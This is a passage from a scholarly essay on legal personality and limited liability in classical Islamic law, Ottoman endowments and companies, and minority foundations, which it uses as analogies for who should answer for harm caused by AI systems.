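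None of this quite establishes who owed the lender. According to Abd Elrahman, Hanafi opinion denied that a waqf had a dhimma separate from its administrator's. If so, the administrator owed even an authorised debt and had a claim on the waqf's income to cover it. Some Maliki jurists were more willing to treat the institution as a holder of rights. Usmani, in *Limited Financial Liability and the Islamic Viewpoint*, reports their statement that a mosque can own things, though its capacity to do so is constructive, whereas a human being's is physical. One of them, Ahmad al-Dardir, upheld bequests to a mosque, and even to an inn or a bridge, provided that it was waqf. However, his ruling concerns ownership, and the capacity to own property does not necessarily include the capacity to owe debts.

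The two ways of describing the debt give the same result until the money runs out. Suppose the repaired house burns down after a year, with 200 dinars still unpaid. The lender loses that sum if the waqf was the debtor, but if the mutawalli was, the lender can still claim it from him, and he has lost the fund that would have reimbursed him. Treating the mutawalli as the debtor is better for lenders, but it would give a prudent person a good reason to refuse the post.

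The Calcutta judges had to decide who would bear a loss of this kind. The government had demanded Rs 1,275 from a waqf as its share of the cost of partitioning an estate, and had set a date in May 1895 to sell the land if nobody paid. The mutawalli stopped the sale by borrowing Rs 1,000 against some of his own property and part of the waqf's. A lower court held the mortgage void over the waqf's property. The High Court upheld it because nobody disputed that the loan was needed, and a court could approve it afterward.

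But the lender had charged 12 per cent a year, compounded quarterly, and the judges saw no necessity for a waqf to borrow on such terms. At that rate the debt would have reached about Rs 4,600 by the time of the judgment, even after a repayment of Rs 500. The judges recalculated it at 9 per cent simple interest and allowed Rs 1,790 from the waqf's income. For anything more, the lender's successors had to rely on the relief the lower court had already given them, which was not against the waqf. The waqf therefore paid only for what it had needed, and the people who had made the bad bargain bore the rest of the cost. This was a colonial court using translated texts, and the judges admitted that the analogy between a qadi and a British Indian judge was "more or less artificial". Still, the case shows that a court could apply the old rules to the accounts of a particular loan.

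Clavel, a French writer whom the judges quoted, reported that a beneficiary's creditors had no claim on the endowed land. So the waqf had complete entity shielding, though its status as a person was unsettled. The shielding followed from taking the property out of trade, so even jurists who denied the waqf a dhimma could accept it.

### The treasury's debts

The bayt al-mal took the estates of people who died without heirs, paid soldiers, and in some cases paid blood money, the compensation for a killing, when the killer had no kin to pay it. Usmani, a jurist who sat on the Shariat Appellate Bench of Pakistan's Supreme Court, regards it as a juristic person in all but name. His main evidence is al-Sarakhsi's ruling that if the land-tax department had no money for the army, the ruler could take the soldiers' pay from the alms department, and the land-tax department would then owe that amount.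 Usmani argues that because the ruler did not owe the debt personally, each department must have been a separate entity that could lend, borrow, sue and be sued.

The last step is the weakest. A family that keeps its rent and school fees in separate jars may borrow from one jar and write a note to put the money back. The note reminds the family which purpose to fund first from the next wages, and nobody thinks a jar is in debt. Al-Sarakhsi's rule served the same purpose by protecting the recipients of alms from a ruler who preferred to pay soldiers. Usmani cites no lawsuit between two departments, and one is hard to imagine because the same ruler controlled both.

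Debts to outsiders are a better argument for treating the treasury as a legal person. If the treasury owes blood money to a widow and the ruler dies, she still has a claim on public money, and on Usmani's account the ruler's heirs owe her nothing. Whatever owes the debt has outlasted the ruler, and "legal person" is a convenient name for it. The critics whom Siddiqui and Ibrahim survey reply that the treasury, like a waqf, belongs to God, with the public as its beneficiaries, so it needs no other owner. They add that any jurists who spoke of its rights and obligations did so to protect public and private interests. Both camps cite al-Sarakhsi, who wrote that the treasury had rights and obligations but also that capacity requires an intellect. He may have seen no conflict because he was not building a theory of legal personality.

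### An estate with more debts than assets

A merchant dies leaving 600 dinars and debts of 900. Usmani points out that nobody owns the 600 dinars at first. The merchant is dead, the heirs inherit only after the creditors are paid, and the creditors own nothing until someone divides the money. Meanwhile an executor or the heirs manage it, and the expenses of settling the estate come out of it. Leaving those expenses aside, the creditors receive two dinars for every three owed, and they cannot claim the missing 300 from the heirs. Usmani therefore regards the estate as an entity with limited liability, and compares the liquidation of an insolvent company to the death of an insolvent man.

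His opponents say that the merchant still owes the debt, which will lapse only when somebody pays it in full or the creditors forgive it. If neither happens in this life, he will answer for it in the next. The estate is all that creditors can collect from now. I can accept the legal point without their theology, because English law also limits creditors to the value of the estate, and it does so through an executor, without making the estate a person.

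Usmani's comparison has a further difficulty. When an insolvent man dies, the person who incurred the debts and enjoyed the money is gone, but when an insolvent company is dissolved, its shareholders are still alive and may have collected dividends for years. The comparison explains why creditors must stop pursuing something that no longer exists, but it gives no reason to protect the people who profited from it.

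### The slave authorised to trade

Usmani regards another classical rule as the nearest precedent for limited liability. A master could permit a slave to trade with capital that the master supplied. The business and its profits belonged to the master, but the slave could make his own deals. If he fell into debt, the creditors took the cash and stock he held, and if that was not enough they could have him sold. If he owed 900 dinars, held goods worth 300 and was sold for 200, the creditors would recover 500 and could not pursue the master's other property for the remaining 400. A Roman master's liability was similarly limited to the value of the peculium.

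The critics in Siddiqui and Ibrahim's survey answer Usmani on the waqf, the treasury and the indebted estate, but not on the slave. One prominent critic, Imran Ahsan Khan Nyazee, does object elsewhere to reasoning from what he calls "odd precedents", as Foster (2014) notes in *Limited Liability and Islamic Law*. His objection is fair if the aim is to find a juristic person, because the slave was a human being who could reason and agree to a price, and the rule capped the master's losses without creating a new person. The slave is a much stronger precedent for limited liability alone. His case is also the most like an AI agent in outline, since an owner puts up money, leaves the bargaining to someone or something he owns, and keeps the profit. But the creditors' protection included the sale of the slave, which has no real counterpart when the asset is a copy of some software.

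Usmani does not take the precedent as far as modern company law does. He would allow limited liability for public companies, whose many shareholders cannot follow the daily business, and for partners or shareholders who take no active part. He thinks the active shareholders of a private company should always have unlimited liability, because they can find out what it owes. Under that rule, Aron Salomon would have had to pay whatever his company could not. Likewise, someone who ran an AI agent through a private company would be liable for all the company's debts, while a saver with a few shares in a listed developer would not. Usmani presents his argument as initial thinking, not a final verdict.

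### Did the rules imply a person?

The Egyptian jurist Abd al-Razzaq al-Sanhuri, who drafted Egypt's civil code, argued that Islamic law already contained the idea of legal personality. Mahdi Zahraa, a legal scholar in Glasgow, supplied the detailed reasoning in 1995, though he had no classical discussion of the subject to draw on and no classical word for it. As Abd Elrahman reconstructs the argument, Zahraa began with some jurists' presumptions that a fetus was alive, or that a missing person was dead, which they made in order to decide who held certain rights. He found that both presumptions rested on dhimma and the capacity to bear rights and duties. He then applied these two ideas to the waqf, which also seemed to hold rights and owe duties.

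The argument depends on the premise that every right needs a person to hold it. If the income of a waqf is subject to rights and debts, somebody must hold them, and Zahraa proposes the waqf. The premise may well be true, but it does not establish who the holder is. In our roof example, the mutawalli could owe the debt to the lender and the teacher could hold the right to the rent, as in the Hanafi opinion that Zahraa set aside. Abd Elrahman calls Zahraa's method a distortion because it selects favorable opinions from different schools and reverses the order in which the jurists reasoned. A legislature drafting a new code may reasonably choose the rules it likes best, but rules chosen that way are poor evidence of what classical law was.

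Usmani's reasoning has a similar gap. He shows that property bought with a waqf's income belongs to the waqf without becoming part of the original endowment, and that money given to a mosque becomes the mosque's own. He says it follows logically from a waqf's ability to own that it can also buy, sell, owe and sue. This does not follow if the incidents of legal personality can be separated, as Kurki argues. The Hanafi jurists appear to have separated them, since they wrote of property belonging to a waqf but held its manager liable for an unauthorised loan.

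One of Usmani's examples is the Shafi‘i rule that partners who mix their assets pay zakat, the obligatory alms, on the combined stock. Two herders with twenty sheep each owe nothing separately, because the duty starts at forty, but they owe one sheep if they pool their flocks. Usmani considers the pool close to a juristic person, though not exactly one. Siddiqui and Ibrahim report the reply that the rule exists to raise more alms. They also report that Abu Hanifa, founder of the Hanafi school, regarded zakat as an act of worship, while the founders of the other three schools regarded it as a financial obligation. The pool may therefore only be a way of measuring what the two herders owe.

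Kuran finds only natural persons in classical Islamic law and classifies the waqf as an unincorporated trust. He suggests that early jurists had no use for corporations, which might have encouraged factions when Islam's mission was to build a single community. Nyazee agrees that there were no juristic persons, but he thinks the jurists understood the idea and declined to apply it to the treasury or the waqf. Scholars who agree with him point out that the jurists who worked out the law of these institutions never treated trading firms as juristic persons. That silence is equally consistent with the jurists never having felt the need to do so. *The Financial Distress of Corporate Personality*, which sets out the case of contemporary jurists who find juristic persons in Islamic law, accepts that most earlier scholars of the four schools did not expressly mention an artificial person.

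I find Foster's position the most convincing. He considers it certain that classical partnerships had no legal personality, reports that scholars are divided about the waqf, and concludes from this uncertainty that the concept was not particularly important. Jurists who wrote about partnerships were interested in what partners owed one another and hardly considered the firm's creditors as a separate problem, so asking whether they accepted limited liability is anachronistic. Foster also rejects Usmani's claim that limited liability follows from personality, and the Act under which Salomon registered his company supports Foster on this point.

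So treating an endowment as if it owed something does not make it a person, since this may only mean that a manager can pay a certain bill out of a certain fund. It means more than that when the debt stays with the fund after the manager leaves and the lender must bear the loss if the fund falls short. On the Hanafi view, a waqf does not meet the second condition. The treasury comes nearer to meeting both.

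‘Arafa (2023) argues for the legal personality of the mosque, the state and the waqf, and treats legal personality as a question of siyasa shar‘iyya, the part of public affairs that classical jurists left to the ruler's discretion. On this approach a parliament may create juristic persons to meet present needs even if scholars disagree about the past, but it would have to justify them by their effects. Gulf states whose legal systems draw on Islamic law have put corporate personality into their civil codes.

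### The manager pays first

Even where Hanafi jurists did not recognise the waqf (endowment) as a legal person, a lender could sue its administrator, the mutawalli. A mutawalli who borrowed on his own authority owed the money himself. To charge the debt to the endowment, he had to show a judge beforehand that the loan was necessary. The rule made the person best able to refuse an unjustified loan repay it, and it gave him a reason to seek supervision. If a legal person had owed the debt in his place, the supervision would have had to come from somewhere else.

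The same order of claims would suit an AI system with money set aside for accidents. The delivery robot in the previous section injured a cyclist and had £20,000 against damages of £300,000. Under the waqf model, the cyclist would claim the £300,000 from the operator. The operator could take the £20,000 from the robot's fund if it had followed the rules the regulator set when approving the robot. Otherwise, it would have to pay the whole sum itself. The European Parliament's scheme reversed this order, with claims going first to insurance and a fund.

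Jurists who oppose limited liability have a maxim that fits the operator's position, al-kharaj bi-l-daman, which Foster translates as "profit through risk". Whoever takes the revenue from a thing must also bear its losses. Foster treats the maxim as a starting point and sees no institution with enough authority to say exactly what it requires of a modern company. Applied to operators, it helps victims only if they can find the operator and the operator has enough money to pay.

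### AI and the test of capacity

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy is a body of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which represents Muslim-majority states. Its *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from a meeting in Doha in May 2025, permits the development and use of AI by default, subject to conditions such as a lawful purpose, the protection of rights and transparency. The resolution does not rule on legal personality for AI and only recommends a study of whether the law may grant AI that status.

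Ashaari and colleagues reviewed the 33 papers written by jurists and academics for the meeting, including one by Subri, a co-author of the review. Only eight of the papers dealt mainly with capacity. All eight concluded that an AI system cannot be a mukallaf, someone answerable under religious law, because it lacks a sound mind, free will and moral awareness. They inferred that it has no dhimma and neither kind of capacity, so it cannot make a valid contract of its own, and the people who use it answer for what it does. Agreement among these eight is solid, but it cannot be taken as the view of all 33.

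Their reasoning alone would also rule out companies, which have no mind or will. So Ashaari and colleagues add a second ground, taken from earlier writing on the subject. Islamic jurisprudence can recognise a company or public institution as a juristic person because it has human representatives and a structure of responsibility. An AI system has neither, and remains a technical tool that depends on people. On this view, a company doesn't need to think to qualify, because people with full capacity act for it and answer to others.

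This second ground is much better, but it is also narrower. It counts against an AI system that acts entirely for itself, as Salib and Goldstein propose, but not against an A-corp, which has a human owner. Giving an AI system a board of human guardians would also remove the objection, although the result would closely resemble a company or a waqf. The contrast also holds only if Islamic law recognises companies, which Nyazee and several Pakistani seminaries dispute. If they are right, an AI system and a company are both outside the law of persons.

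Another weakness of the appeal to mind and will is that it is a poor reason to deny AI systems the capacity to bear, which newborns have. It is a good reason to deny them the capacity to act, since a contract requires intention and consent, and the reviewers doubt whether an automated financial adviser has either when it trades. To deny AI systems the capacity to bear, a jurist has to rely on the covenant or some other feature peculiar to human beings. Ashaari and colleagues do so when they discuss artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that could match human thought in all areas. They complain that most of the papers failed to distinguish such systems from narrow tools, yet they conclude that even a general system would not be answerable under religious law because it has no soul, an answer that no improvement in what AI systems can do would change.

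A minority of the papers were more open to giving AI some legal capacity. Muhammad Akram Lal al-Din of Malaysia set out three possibilities: no capacity at all, a limited capacity to bear, and perhaps in some settings a capacity to act. He called for jurists, engineers and lawyers to work together on fresh legal reasoning. The law might recognise what an AI system does in managing assets or carrying out automated contracts, but not in matters that require intention and conscience. Badr al-Hasan al-Qasimi of India cautiously suggested making AI a juristic person, and Samar al-Sa‘fi of Tunisia was open to recognising some of its functions within limits. None of these proposals would release the people behind the system from liability. Lal al-Din would spread responsibility in layers over creators, owners, users and developers, and al-Qasimi would still make manufacturers, owners or users pay.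 The proposed status is mainly meant to make commerce easier, and it does not cap anybody's liability.

Seven papers dealt mainly with compensation and agreed that existing rules were enough. Two compared an AI system to a riding animal, whose rider is liable for the damage it does while under control. Several divided liability by cause, so that a manufacturer pays for a defect and a user pays for carelessness. These rules are workable and give the injured person a human defendant, but they help less when nobody was careless and nobody can identify a defect. Fayid Muhammad Sa‘id's paper on medical AI held doctors and hospitals liable but excused them where there was no negligence, which would leave the patient with the loss.

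The comparison with an animal also assumes a rider, and the agent that outlives its owner in Leibo and colleagues' example has none. When no kinsman could pay compensation for a death, classical law sent the victim's family to the treasury. A public fund for injuries caused by ownerless systems would follow that example without requiring anyone to decide whether the system had a dhimma.

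## Endowments and companies in Ottoman economic history

The Hanafi rule that made a manager repay any unauthorised loan worked only if a judge looked at the accounts. Legal texts cannot show whether judges did so, but the Ottoman Empire left a great many endowment deeds, court registers and lists of companies that give some idea. Its courts also worked for centuries without the corporation, until the government borrowed the form from France in the nineteenth century. Kuran argues from this record that the lack of a corporation did little damage in the Middle Ages but left Middle Eastern businesses small and short-lived when industry began to need large ones.

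### From the deed to the judge

A waqf normally began with one person who owned land or a building outright. Suppose a merchant in Aleppo owns a row of shops that bring in 1,000 silver coins a year, and wants to maintain a roadside inn for travellers. He registers a deed in court that bars the sale of the shops and assigns their rent to the inn. The deed also names a manager and sets the manager's pay and the method for choosing a successor. From then on a judge enforces the deed, and follows local custom on matters it doesn't cover. If the rent looked too small to support the inn, the court could refuse to register the deed.

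Founders financed a wide range of services this way. The fourteenth-century traveller Ibn Battuta described waqfs that paved streets, supplied drinking water and bought wedding outfits for poor brides.

Besides piety and prestige, founders had financial reasons to endow property. Our merchant could appoint himself manager, pay himself 400 of the 1,000 coins, hire his cousins and name a daughter as his successor, whereas the ordinary inheritance rules would have divided the shops among several heirs. Endowment also protected his wealth from the sultan, because rulers who confiscated private fortunes in hard times hesitated to touch property that the public regarded as sacred. Most founders had a mix of these motives. Kuran cites a study of eighteenth-century Turkey in which only 7 per cent of waqfs benefited the founder's family alone.

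He describes the result as an unspoken bargain in which the ruler gave up a chance to confiscate property and the founder committed to a public service that the state would not have to fund. The fixed terms made this commitment believable. A manager who could rewrite the deed might close the inn and keep all 1,000 coins, so the law required each manager to follow the founder's instructions.

Judges therefore mattered a great deal, and they expected payment for supervising waqfs. They held their posts briefly and could not count on getting another, which encouraged them to make as much money as they could from each one. Corruption over waqfs is a recurring theme in the region's legal history. Outsiders with a grievance could at least identify someone to sue. In cases from the court of Galata, in Istanbul, in the 1680s, they sued the manager and not the waqf. The manager's own property was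 at risk, and the court usually charged him for protection from an unfair claim.

### The cost of fixed terms

Suppose the trade route moves and travellers no longer stop at the merchant's inn. On the usual view, the rent would go to the poor by default, and the manager could not use it to open another inn on the new road. The waqf also could not merge with a second one that maintained a half-empty inn nearby. The travellers and the innkeeper would have no vote, because the founder, who might have died a century earlier, had already decided these matters.

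Kuran illustrates the drawback by comparing the madrasa, a college financed by a waqf, with the European university. Paris and Oxford also began as trusts, in 1180 and 1249 by his dating, and waqf law may have influenced the earliest Oxford colleges. But the universities soon became corporations that could change their own rules. They awarded degrees as institutions, whereas a madrasa student received a certificate from an individual teacher. The founder's directions still bound the madrasa, and its curriculum changed less over the centuries. Kuran regards this rigidity as a basic cause of the region's intellectual decline, though he accepts that there were many others.

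The comparison combines two differences, because universities had legal personality and also governed themselves. Only self-government explains why they could change what they taught. A legislature could create a legal person whose purposes nobody may alter, or let an unincorporated trust amend its own terms. For a fund meant to compensate people harmed by AI systems, the power to revise its rules as the technology changes may matter more than whether the fund is a legal person.

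*The Corporate Waqf in Law and Practice* (Saad 2019) argues that classical law was also less rigid than Kuran's account suggests. All four Sunni schools let a founder reserve the right to amend the deed, repeatedly if the deed said so. A founder could also give the manager this power. Kuran mentions a narrower version, in which the parties could make one set of changes before the terms became fixed. How much this disagreement matters depends on how many founders included such clauses and how many managers used them, which the legal rule alone cannot show.

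The cash waqf is a clearer case of adaptation. Its founder endowed money, which the manager lent out, and the interest paid for the service. Many jurists objected that coins, unlike land, are not permanent and that interest is sinful. But Ebussuud, the leading Ottoman jurist of the sixteenth century, defended the practice. According to Saad, it had become the most common form of endowment by 1560. Ottoman jurists thus changed the institution without a parliament or a theory of legal persons.

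Even so, the cash waqfs did not grow into banks, which supports Kuran's point about pooling. Cash waqfs could not merge to make larger loans, although moneylenders could combine their capital for short periods. In 1640 the cauldron makers of Istanbul had a common fund of 76,000 aspers, about what a skilled builder earned in eight years. The fund was a cash waqf, and Kuran calls it a rudimentary bank because dozens of guild members had paid into it. It was the largest such fund in the most detailed study of the city's seventeenth-century guilds, and few others copied it.

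The fixed terms protected an endowment from its manager better than from the government. In 1826 Sultan Mahmud II created a ministry of waqfs, which gradually took over endowments that had been run separately. The government could then spend their income largely as it saw fit, and some of it went to new municipal services. Since the property formally remained waqf, the sultan avoided the scandal of open confiscation. The judges were in a poor position to resist because the state appointed them. In 1924 the Turkish republic replaced the ministry with a General Directorate of Waqfs, according to İstanbul Tarihi's *The History of Waqfs and Their Administration*. A compensation fund for AI accidents would face a similar danger if the department that supervised it could also spend its money.

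### The sultan's ferry company

The Şirket-i Hayriye, the ferry company that Kuran uses to show the lack of entity shielding, belonged to the same period of reform. İstanbul Tarihi's *The Issue of the Establishment of the Şirket-i Hayriyye* reproduces the decree by which Sultan Abdülmecid approved the company on 30 September 1850. The plan was for seven ferries, five for passengers on the Bosphorus and two for freight to the Black Sea. The company received a twenty-five-year concession, and the imperial shipyard moved its own ferries to other routes. The decree provided for 1,500 shares at 3,000 kuruş each. Members of the government promised to buy 157, and an attached list names buyers for 925.

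Kuran gives the founding date as 1851 and the number of shares as 2,000. The date probably comes from a later decree on the company's privileges, dated 16 January 1851. The cost of the ferries may explain the extra shares. The encyclopedia entry *Şirket-i Hayriye* puts the company's capital at 60,000 lira and the cost of each ferry at 7,000. Seven ferries would then have cost 49,000 lira, but 1,500 shares at 3,000 kuruş (30 lira) would have raised only 45,000. Selling 2,000 shares at the same price would have raised the full 60,000.

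An ordinary Islamic partnership ended when any partner died or withdrew. If a shareholder in the ferry company died, someone else took over the shares and the boats kept running. Tradable shares therefore let the company outlive its shareholders without making it a legal person, but only the sultan's patronage protected it from their private creditors.

Patronage deterred the shareholders' creditors, but it could presumably also deter the company's own, a drawback that company law does not have. Legal personality simplifies litigation, because a coal merchant with an unpaid bill can sue the company without working out which of its managers or investors to name. A merchant dealing with the Şirket-i Hayriye would also have had to consider the influence of its largest shareholder.

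### Counting the companies

Abdülmecid hoped that Muslim businessmen would copy his company, but for half a century very few did. Kuran uses a list of 46 companies from that period, including all the largest. Foreigners and local minorities under foreign protection were the main or only founders of 43 of them, and all 43 were corporations. Under treaties known as the capitulations, European consuls could hear their own citizens' disputes, and they extended this protection to many Ottoman Christians and Jews. These founders therefore had some access to foreign courts, where judges understood what a corporation was.

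The other three companies on the list were the ferry company, a second shipping company that the government incorporated in 1906, and the Karamürsel Fez and Broadcloth Company. A group of Muslim Turks had founded Karamürsel in 1891, with tradable shares but no legal personality. It was the only private company on the list in which Muslims held a majority.

The Ottoman parliament passed a law on corporations in 1908. Kuran reports 58 traded companies for the years 1908 to 1920, of which 56 were corporations. Muslims alone founded 28 of these, and groups of mixed religion founded another 10. The number of new non-profit associations in Istanbul also rose, from 36 in the decade to 1907 to 438 in the decade after.

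İstanbul Tarihi's *Corporations Established in Istanbul (1887-1918)* gives a different count, with only nine corporations before 1908 and 130 by 1918. The difference probably depends partly on whether a company headquartered in London or Paris counts as Ottoman. The same page calls the ferry company the first Ottoman corporation, founded in 1850, but its table dates the corporation to 1888. That would fit Kuran's description if the company began without legal personality and acquired it later. Whichever figures are right, the number of corporations rose steeply after 1908.

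It is harder to say that the new law caused the rise. The commercial code of 1850, translated largely from the French, already let the government authorise corporations, though Muslim merchants rarely asked it to. Even after the change in 1908, each new corporation needed official permission, a requirement that Turkey kept until the 1950s.

Too much else happened at the same time to attribute the growth in associations and Muslim-owned businesses to the statute on business corporations. In 1908 a revolution restored the constitution and ended three decades of autocratic rule under Abdülhamid II, during which people had been afraid to start clubs or charities. A new law on associations followed in 1909. That makes it unlikely that a statute on business corporations accounts for the 438 associations. In 1914 the government abolished the capitulations, which ended the advantage that foreign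 protection had given some businesses. During the war it sponsored Muslim-owned companies, many of whose founders had political connections. It also carried out the Armenian genocide and seized the victims' property, so some of the Muslim businesses in the later lists grew because their competitors had been driven out.

### Did the missing corporation hold the economy back?

Kuran does not claim that Islam forbade the corporation. He notes that some early jurists accepted that a mosque could receive gifts, and that the caliph Ali was said to have ruled that the furnishings of the Kaaba, the sanctuary in Mecca, belonged to the Kaaba itself. Reformers could have built on these rulings if enough merchants had wanted them to. He thinks few did, and attributes this to the law of inheritance.

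If two merchants financed a voyage together and one died, leaving a widow and five children, the partnership ended and the survivor had to settle with six heirs before trading again. If the heirs wanted cash, he might have to sell the cargo at a bad time. Merchants could reduce this risk by having few partners and short contracts, but such partnerships had little need for standard bookkeeping or a market in shares. Without these, a corporation would have struggled to attract investors. Kuran and other researchers collected more than 4,000 commercial and financial cases heard in Istanbul's Islamic courts between 1550 and 1692, and found no business more complex than the partnerships in classical treatises. This is good evidence about ordinary commerce, although families that settled their affairs privately would not appear in court records.

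Kuran's own account of tax farming points to a different obstacle, the state. A tax farmer paid the government for the right to collect a tax and kept what he collected. In 1695 the government began to sell these rights for life, which raised their price. Investors responded by forming long partnerships, taking turns as managers and selling their stakes to one another, which was illegal but officially tolerated. Within a few decades they had something close to a stock market. Early in the nineteenth century, officials worried about losing control of the revenue restricted the number of shares, and from 1812 the government took the farms back. These investors did want larger and more durable organisations, but a companies act would have been little help to them because the government could still cancel the business.

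Kuran's comparison with Europe also needs care because it uses the Medici bank, the Dutch East India Company and the University of Paris, which were among the most successful organisations of their time. He accepts that most small businesses in Europe remained partnerships or family firms, and that partnerships were still the most common form in nineteenth-century France. English founders could not incorporate without special permission until 1844, when industrialisation was already well advanced. He cites an estimate that joint-stock companies held 15 per cent of England's reproducible capital in 1760 and 24.5 per cent in 1840. They were therefore important well before incorporation was easy, though other kinds of owner still held about three-quarters of the capital in 1840.

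Some historians doubt that institutions explain so much. Alff (2018), in *Levantine Joint-Stock Companies, Trans-Mediterranean Partnerships, and Nineteenth-Century Capitalist Development*, argues against both cultural explanations and the institutional school to which Kuran belongs. She studies families such as the Sursuqs of Beirut, who built up large estates in the Levant and opened branches from Alexandria to Liverpool. They show that Ottoman subjects could run large international businesses. But these families were Christian, so they are weaker evidence against a thesis about the options open to Muslims. The legal historian Korkmaz (2024) treats the arrival of the joint-stock company in Ottoman law as an example of economic forces shaping the law, rather than the law shaping the economy.

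Another explanation is that the people most likely to use corporations had little reason to lobby for a better companies act. A Greek merchant in Salonica who wanted a corporation could set one up in France under French law. A well-connected Muslim could earn more from public office or from securing a government concession for foreigners. On this account, the weak law helped keep businesses small, but it also resulted from who had power in the empire.

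Comparing Muslims with protected minorities comes closer to isolating the effect of law, because both lived in the same cities under the same sultan. The minorities had access to the corporate form and used it, but they also had relatives in European ports, experience of foreign trade and, in some cases, lower taxes. The history makes it very plausible that large, long-lived ventures benefit from entity shielding. We cannot infer from it how much richer the empire would have been if Ottoman law had recognized corporations in 1700, and no one has found two Ottoman provinces that differed only in company law.

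The history does support the benefit of entity shielding, but this too is a limited precedent for AI systems. The ferry company needed entity shielding because it had many investors, each with private creditors. An AI system that belongs to one incorporated developer has no co-owners to protect from each other's creditors. Making the system a legal person might bring other advantages, such as a separate fund for victims, but not the protection that Ottoman investors lacked.

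### Debts, saints and title deeds

Records about religious minorities are more revealing about accountability, because officials gave these communities some features of legal personality and withheld others. In the late sixteenth century the Jews of Jerusalem needed land for a cemetery. The community had no legal standing, so three wealthy members leased a plot for thirty years, each liable for a third of the rent. In 1596 a poor member of the community asked a Muslim judge to excuse him from paying his share of a communal debt, arguing that a community had no standing and so could not bind him. Kuran thinks the man was right about the law, but the judge made him pay. Most of the community's creditors were Muslims, and some were high officials.

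The community could therefore owe money when its creditors were powerful, but it could not lease a graveyard. Individual members in Jerusalem bore the cost of this arrangement, including one who could barely afford it. The duty to pay was also the only right or duty that the European Parliament clearly assigned to electronic persons in 2017.

Churches and schools had similar trouble with land because Ottoman law did not recognise foundations as legal persons before 1912. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Fener Rum Erkek Lisesi Vakfı v. Turkey* (2007), they registered their land in the name of a living person they trusted or a holy person who had died. Some land was registered to the Virgin Mary. If the living person died, their heirs might claim the land, and a saint could not sign a lease or defend a lawsuit.

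Ozil (*Whose property is it?*, 2019) cautions against applying later categories to this period. She finds that the empire's non-Muslim institutions did not usually have the legal status of a waqf and held their property in several ways. The Turkish republic gradually brought them under a waqf framework that it controlled, and the effects appeared mainly in the second half of the twentieth century.

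The Fener case shows how that control could affect a foundation. A 1912 law allowed foundations to own land, and a 1935 law gave legal personality to those that survived from Ottoman times and required them to submit declarations. The foundation behind a Greek Orthodox high school in Istanbul listed its property in its 1936 declaration. It received part of a building as a gift in 1952 and bought another part in 1958. Both times the governor of Istanbul certified that it was a legal entity with the capacity to acquire land. It paid its property taxes for decades.

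In 1974 Turkey's Court of Cassation ruled that the foundations' 1936 declarations were their constitutions. If a minority foundation had not expressly reserved the power to acquire more land, it had never had that power. The court cited the risks such acquisitions might pose to the state. In 1992 the Treasury sued the school's foundation, and four years later a district court cancelled its title and ordered the property returned to the former owners' names. In 2000 the foundation asked to amend its supposed constitution, and officials refused on grounds of public policy.

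The European Court found unanimously that Turkey had violated the foundation's right to property. The foundation could not have foreseen in 1952 that a court would reinterpret the law in 1974. Turkey had to restore the title within three months or pay €890,000.

Legal personality let the foundation bring the case in its own name, without relying on a trustee or a saint, but it had not protected the foundation's land. Officials argued that the foundation lacked the capacity to acquire land, without ever denying that it was a legal person. Supporters of partial personality for AI systems like that a legislature can grant some incidents of personality and withhold others. The same flexibility lets a court or a government take away an incident that the holder depends on, long after people have arranged their affairs around it.

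Turkey changed its law in 2002 and 2003 to let community foundations acquire land, and a 2011 law was meant to return title deeds to foundations whose property the state had seized. Returning the deeds raised the question of who could act for the foundations. A reporting project presented by 1619 Education describes a struggle between city officials, developers and factions within the foundations over valuable land in Istanbul. For years in the 2010s, no regulation allowed the foundations to elect new boards, so although they still existed in law, their members could not replace the people who controlled the assets.

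The religious communities themselves remain in a weaker position. Özbudun (2010), in *Democratic opening, the legal status of non-muslim religious communities*, discusses an opinion of the Venice Commission, the Council of Europe's advisory body on constitutional law. The commission found that the communities' lack of legal personality made it harder for them to own property and go to court. Members can form an association, which in theory can own property, but the news site HyeTert (2019) points out that the property would not belong to the community itself. The communities also cannot create new foundations, because Turkey's civil code forbids foundations that support a particular community, according to the Directorate General of Foundations' *Cemaat (Community) Foundations*.

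### The modern waqf as a shareholder

Muslim foundations in Turkey have had a much easier time since the 1960s, and some now own companies. Saad calls this a corporate waqf, in which a business owner endows shares, trustees vote them, and the dividends go to charity. One of her examples is Turkey's Vehbi Koç foundation, which has a stake in the large Koç industrial group. The Johor Corporation, owned by a Malaysian state, popularised the term when it established a similar waqf in 2006. Under Turkish law, founders could still prescribe how to spend the income, but professional managers ran the companies that produced it. This removed much of the rigidity that Kuran criticised.

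A Turkish statute of 2008 gave foundations full legal personality and added supervision in separate articles. Trustees must publish an annual statement of the foundation's managers, activities, budget, assets and companies, so an outsider can learn far more about it than a traveller could about the accounts of an Ottoman inn. A council of fifteen oversees the system. Five members came from the state directorate, the prime minister nominated five, and the foundations elected five, including one chosen by the minority foundations. Because the government supplied two-thirds of the council, a foundation in dispute with the Treasury would have little reason to rely on it.

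An AI developer could use the same device to provide for accident victims by endowing some of its own shares. If the shares were worth £50 million and paid £1 million a year in dividends, the fund could meet a steady flow of small claims, and the developer's managers could not quietly divert the money. But if one disaster bankrupted the developer, the shares would probably become worthless, because creditors are paid before shareholders. The fund would then be empty when the most victims needed it, unless the trustees had already sold the shares and bought assets unconnected with the developer.

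## Court rulings on idols, mosques, land and rivers

Ottoman churches that registered land in a saint's name had nobody who could defend the saint's title in court. Judges in British India faced a similar problem with Hindu endowments and solved it by treating the idol as the owner and letting people sue in its name. The idol needed protection mainly from its own managers, so in these cases legal personhood worked against the people behind the legal person. Critics fear that AI personhood would instead benefit the people behind the AI.

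### How an idol came to own land

A Hindu who founded a temple or household shrine often gave it land. A manager called a shebait collected the rent and kept up the worship, but did not own the land. After the founder died, it was hard to stop a shebait from selling a field or keeping the rent for himself, because it was unclear whose property he was taking.

The attendants of a temple at Dakor, in western India, claimed the worshippers' gifts as their own. By the 1880s the gifts far exceeded the cost of the services. The attendants' lawyer admitted that they could not sell land given to the god, but they wanted to keep the cash and jewels. Justice West of the Bombay High Court pointed out that they treated the image as a deity when they invited gifts and as a block of stone when they kept them. He reasoned that if the god could own land, it could own jewels too, and whoever held them had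 to spend them on the temple. Five judges of the Supreme Court of India recounted the case in *M Siddiq (D) Thr Lrs Versus Mahant Suresh Das & Ors* (2019), the judgment on the disputed holy site at Ayodhya.

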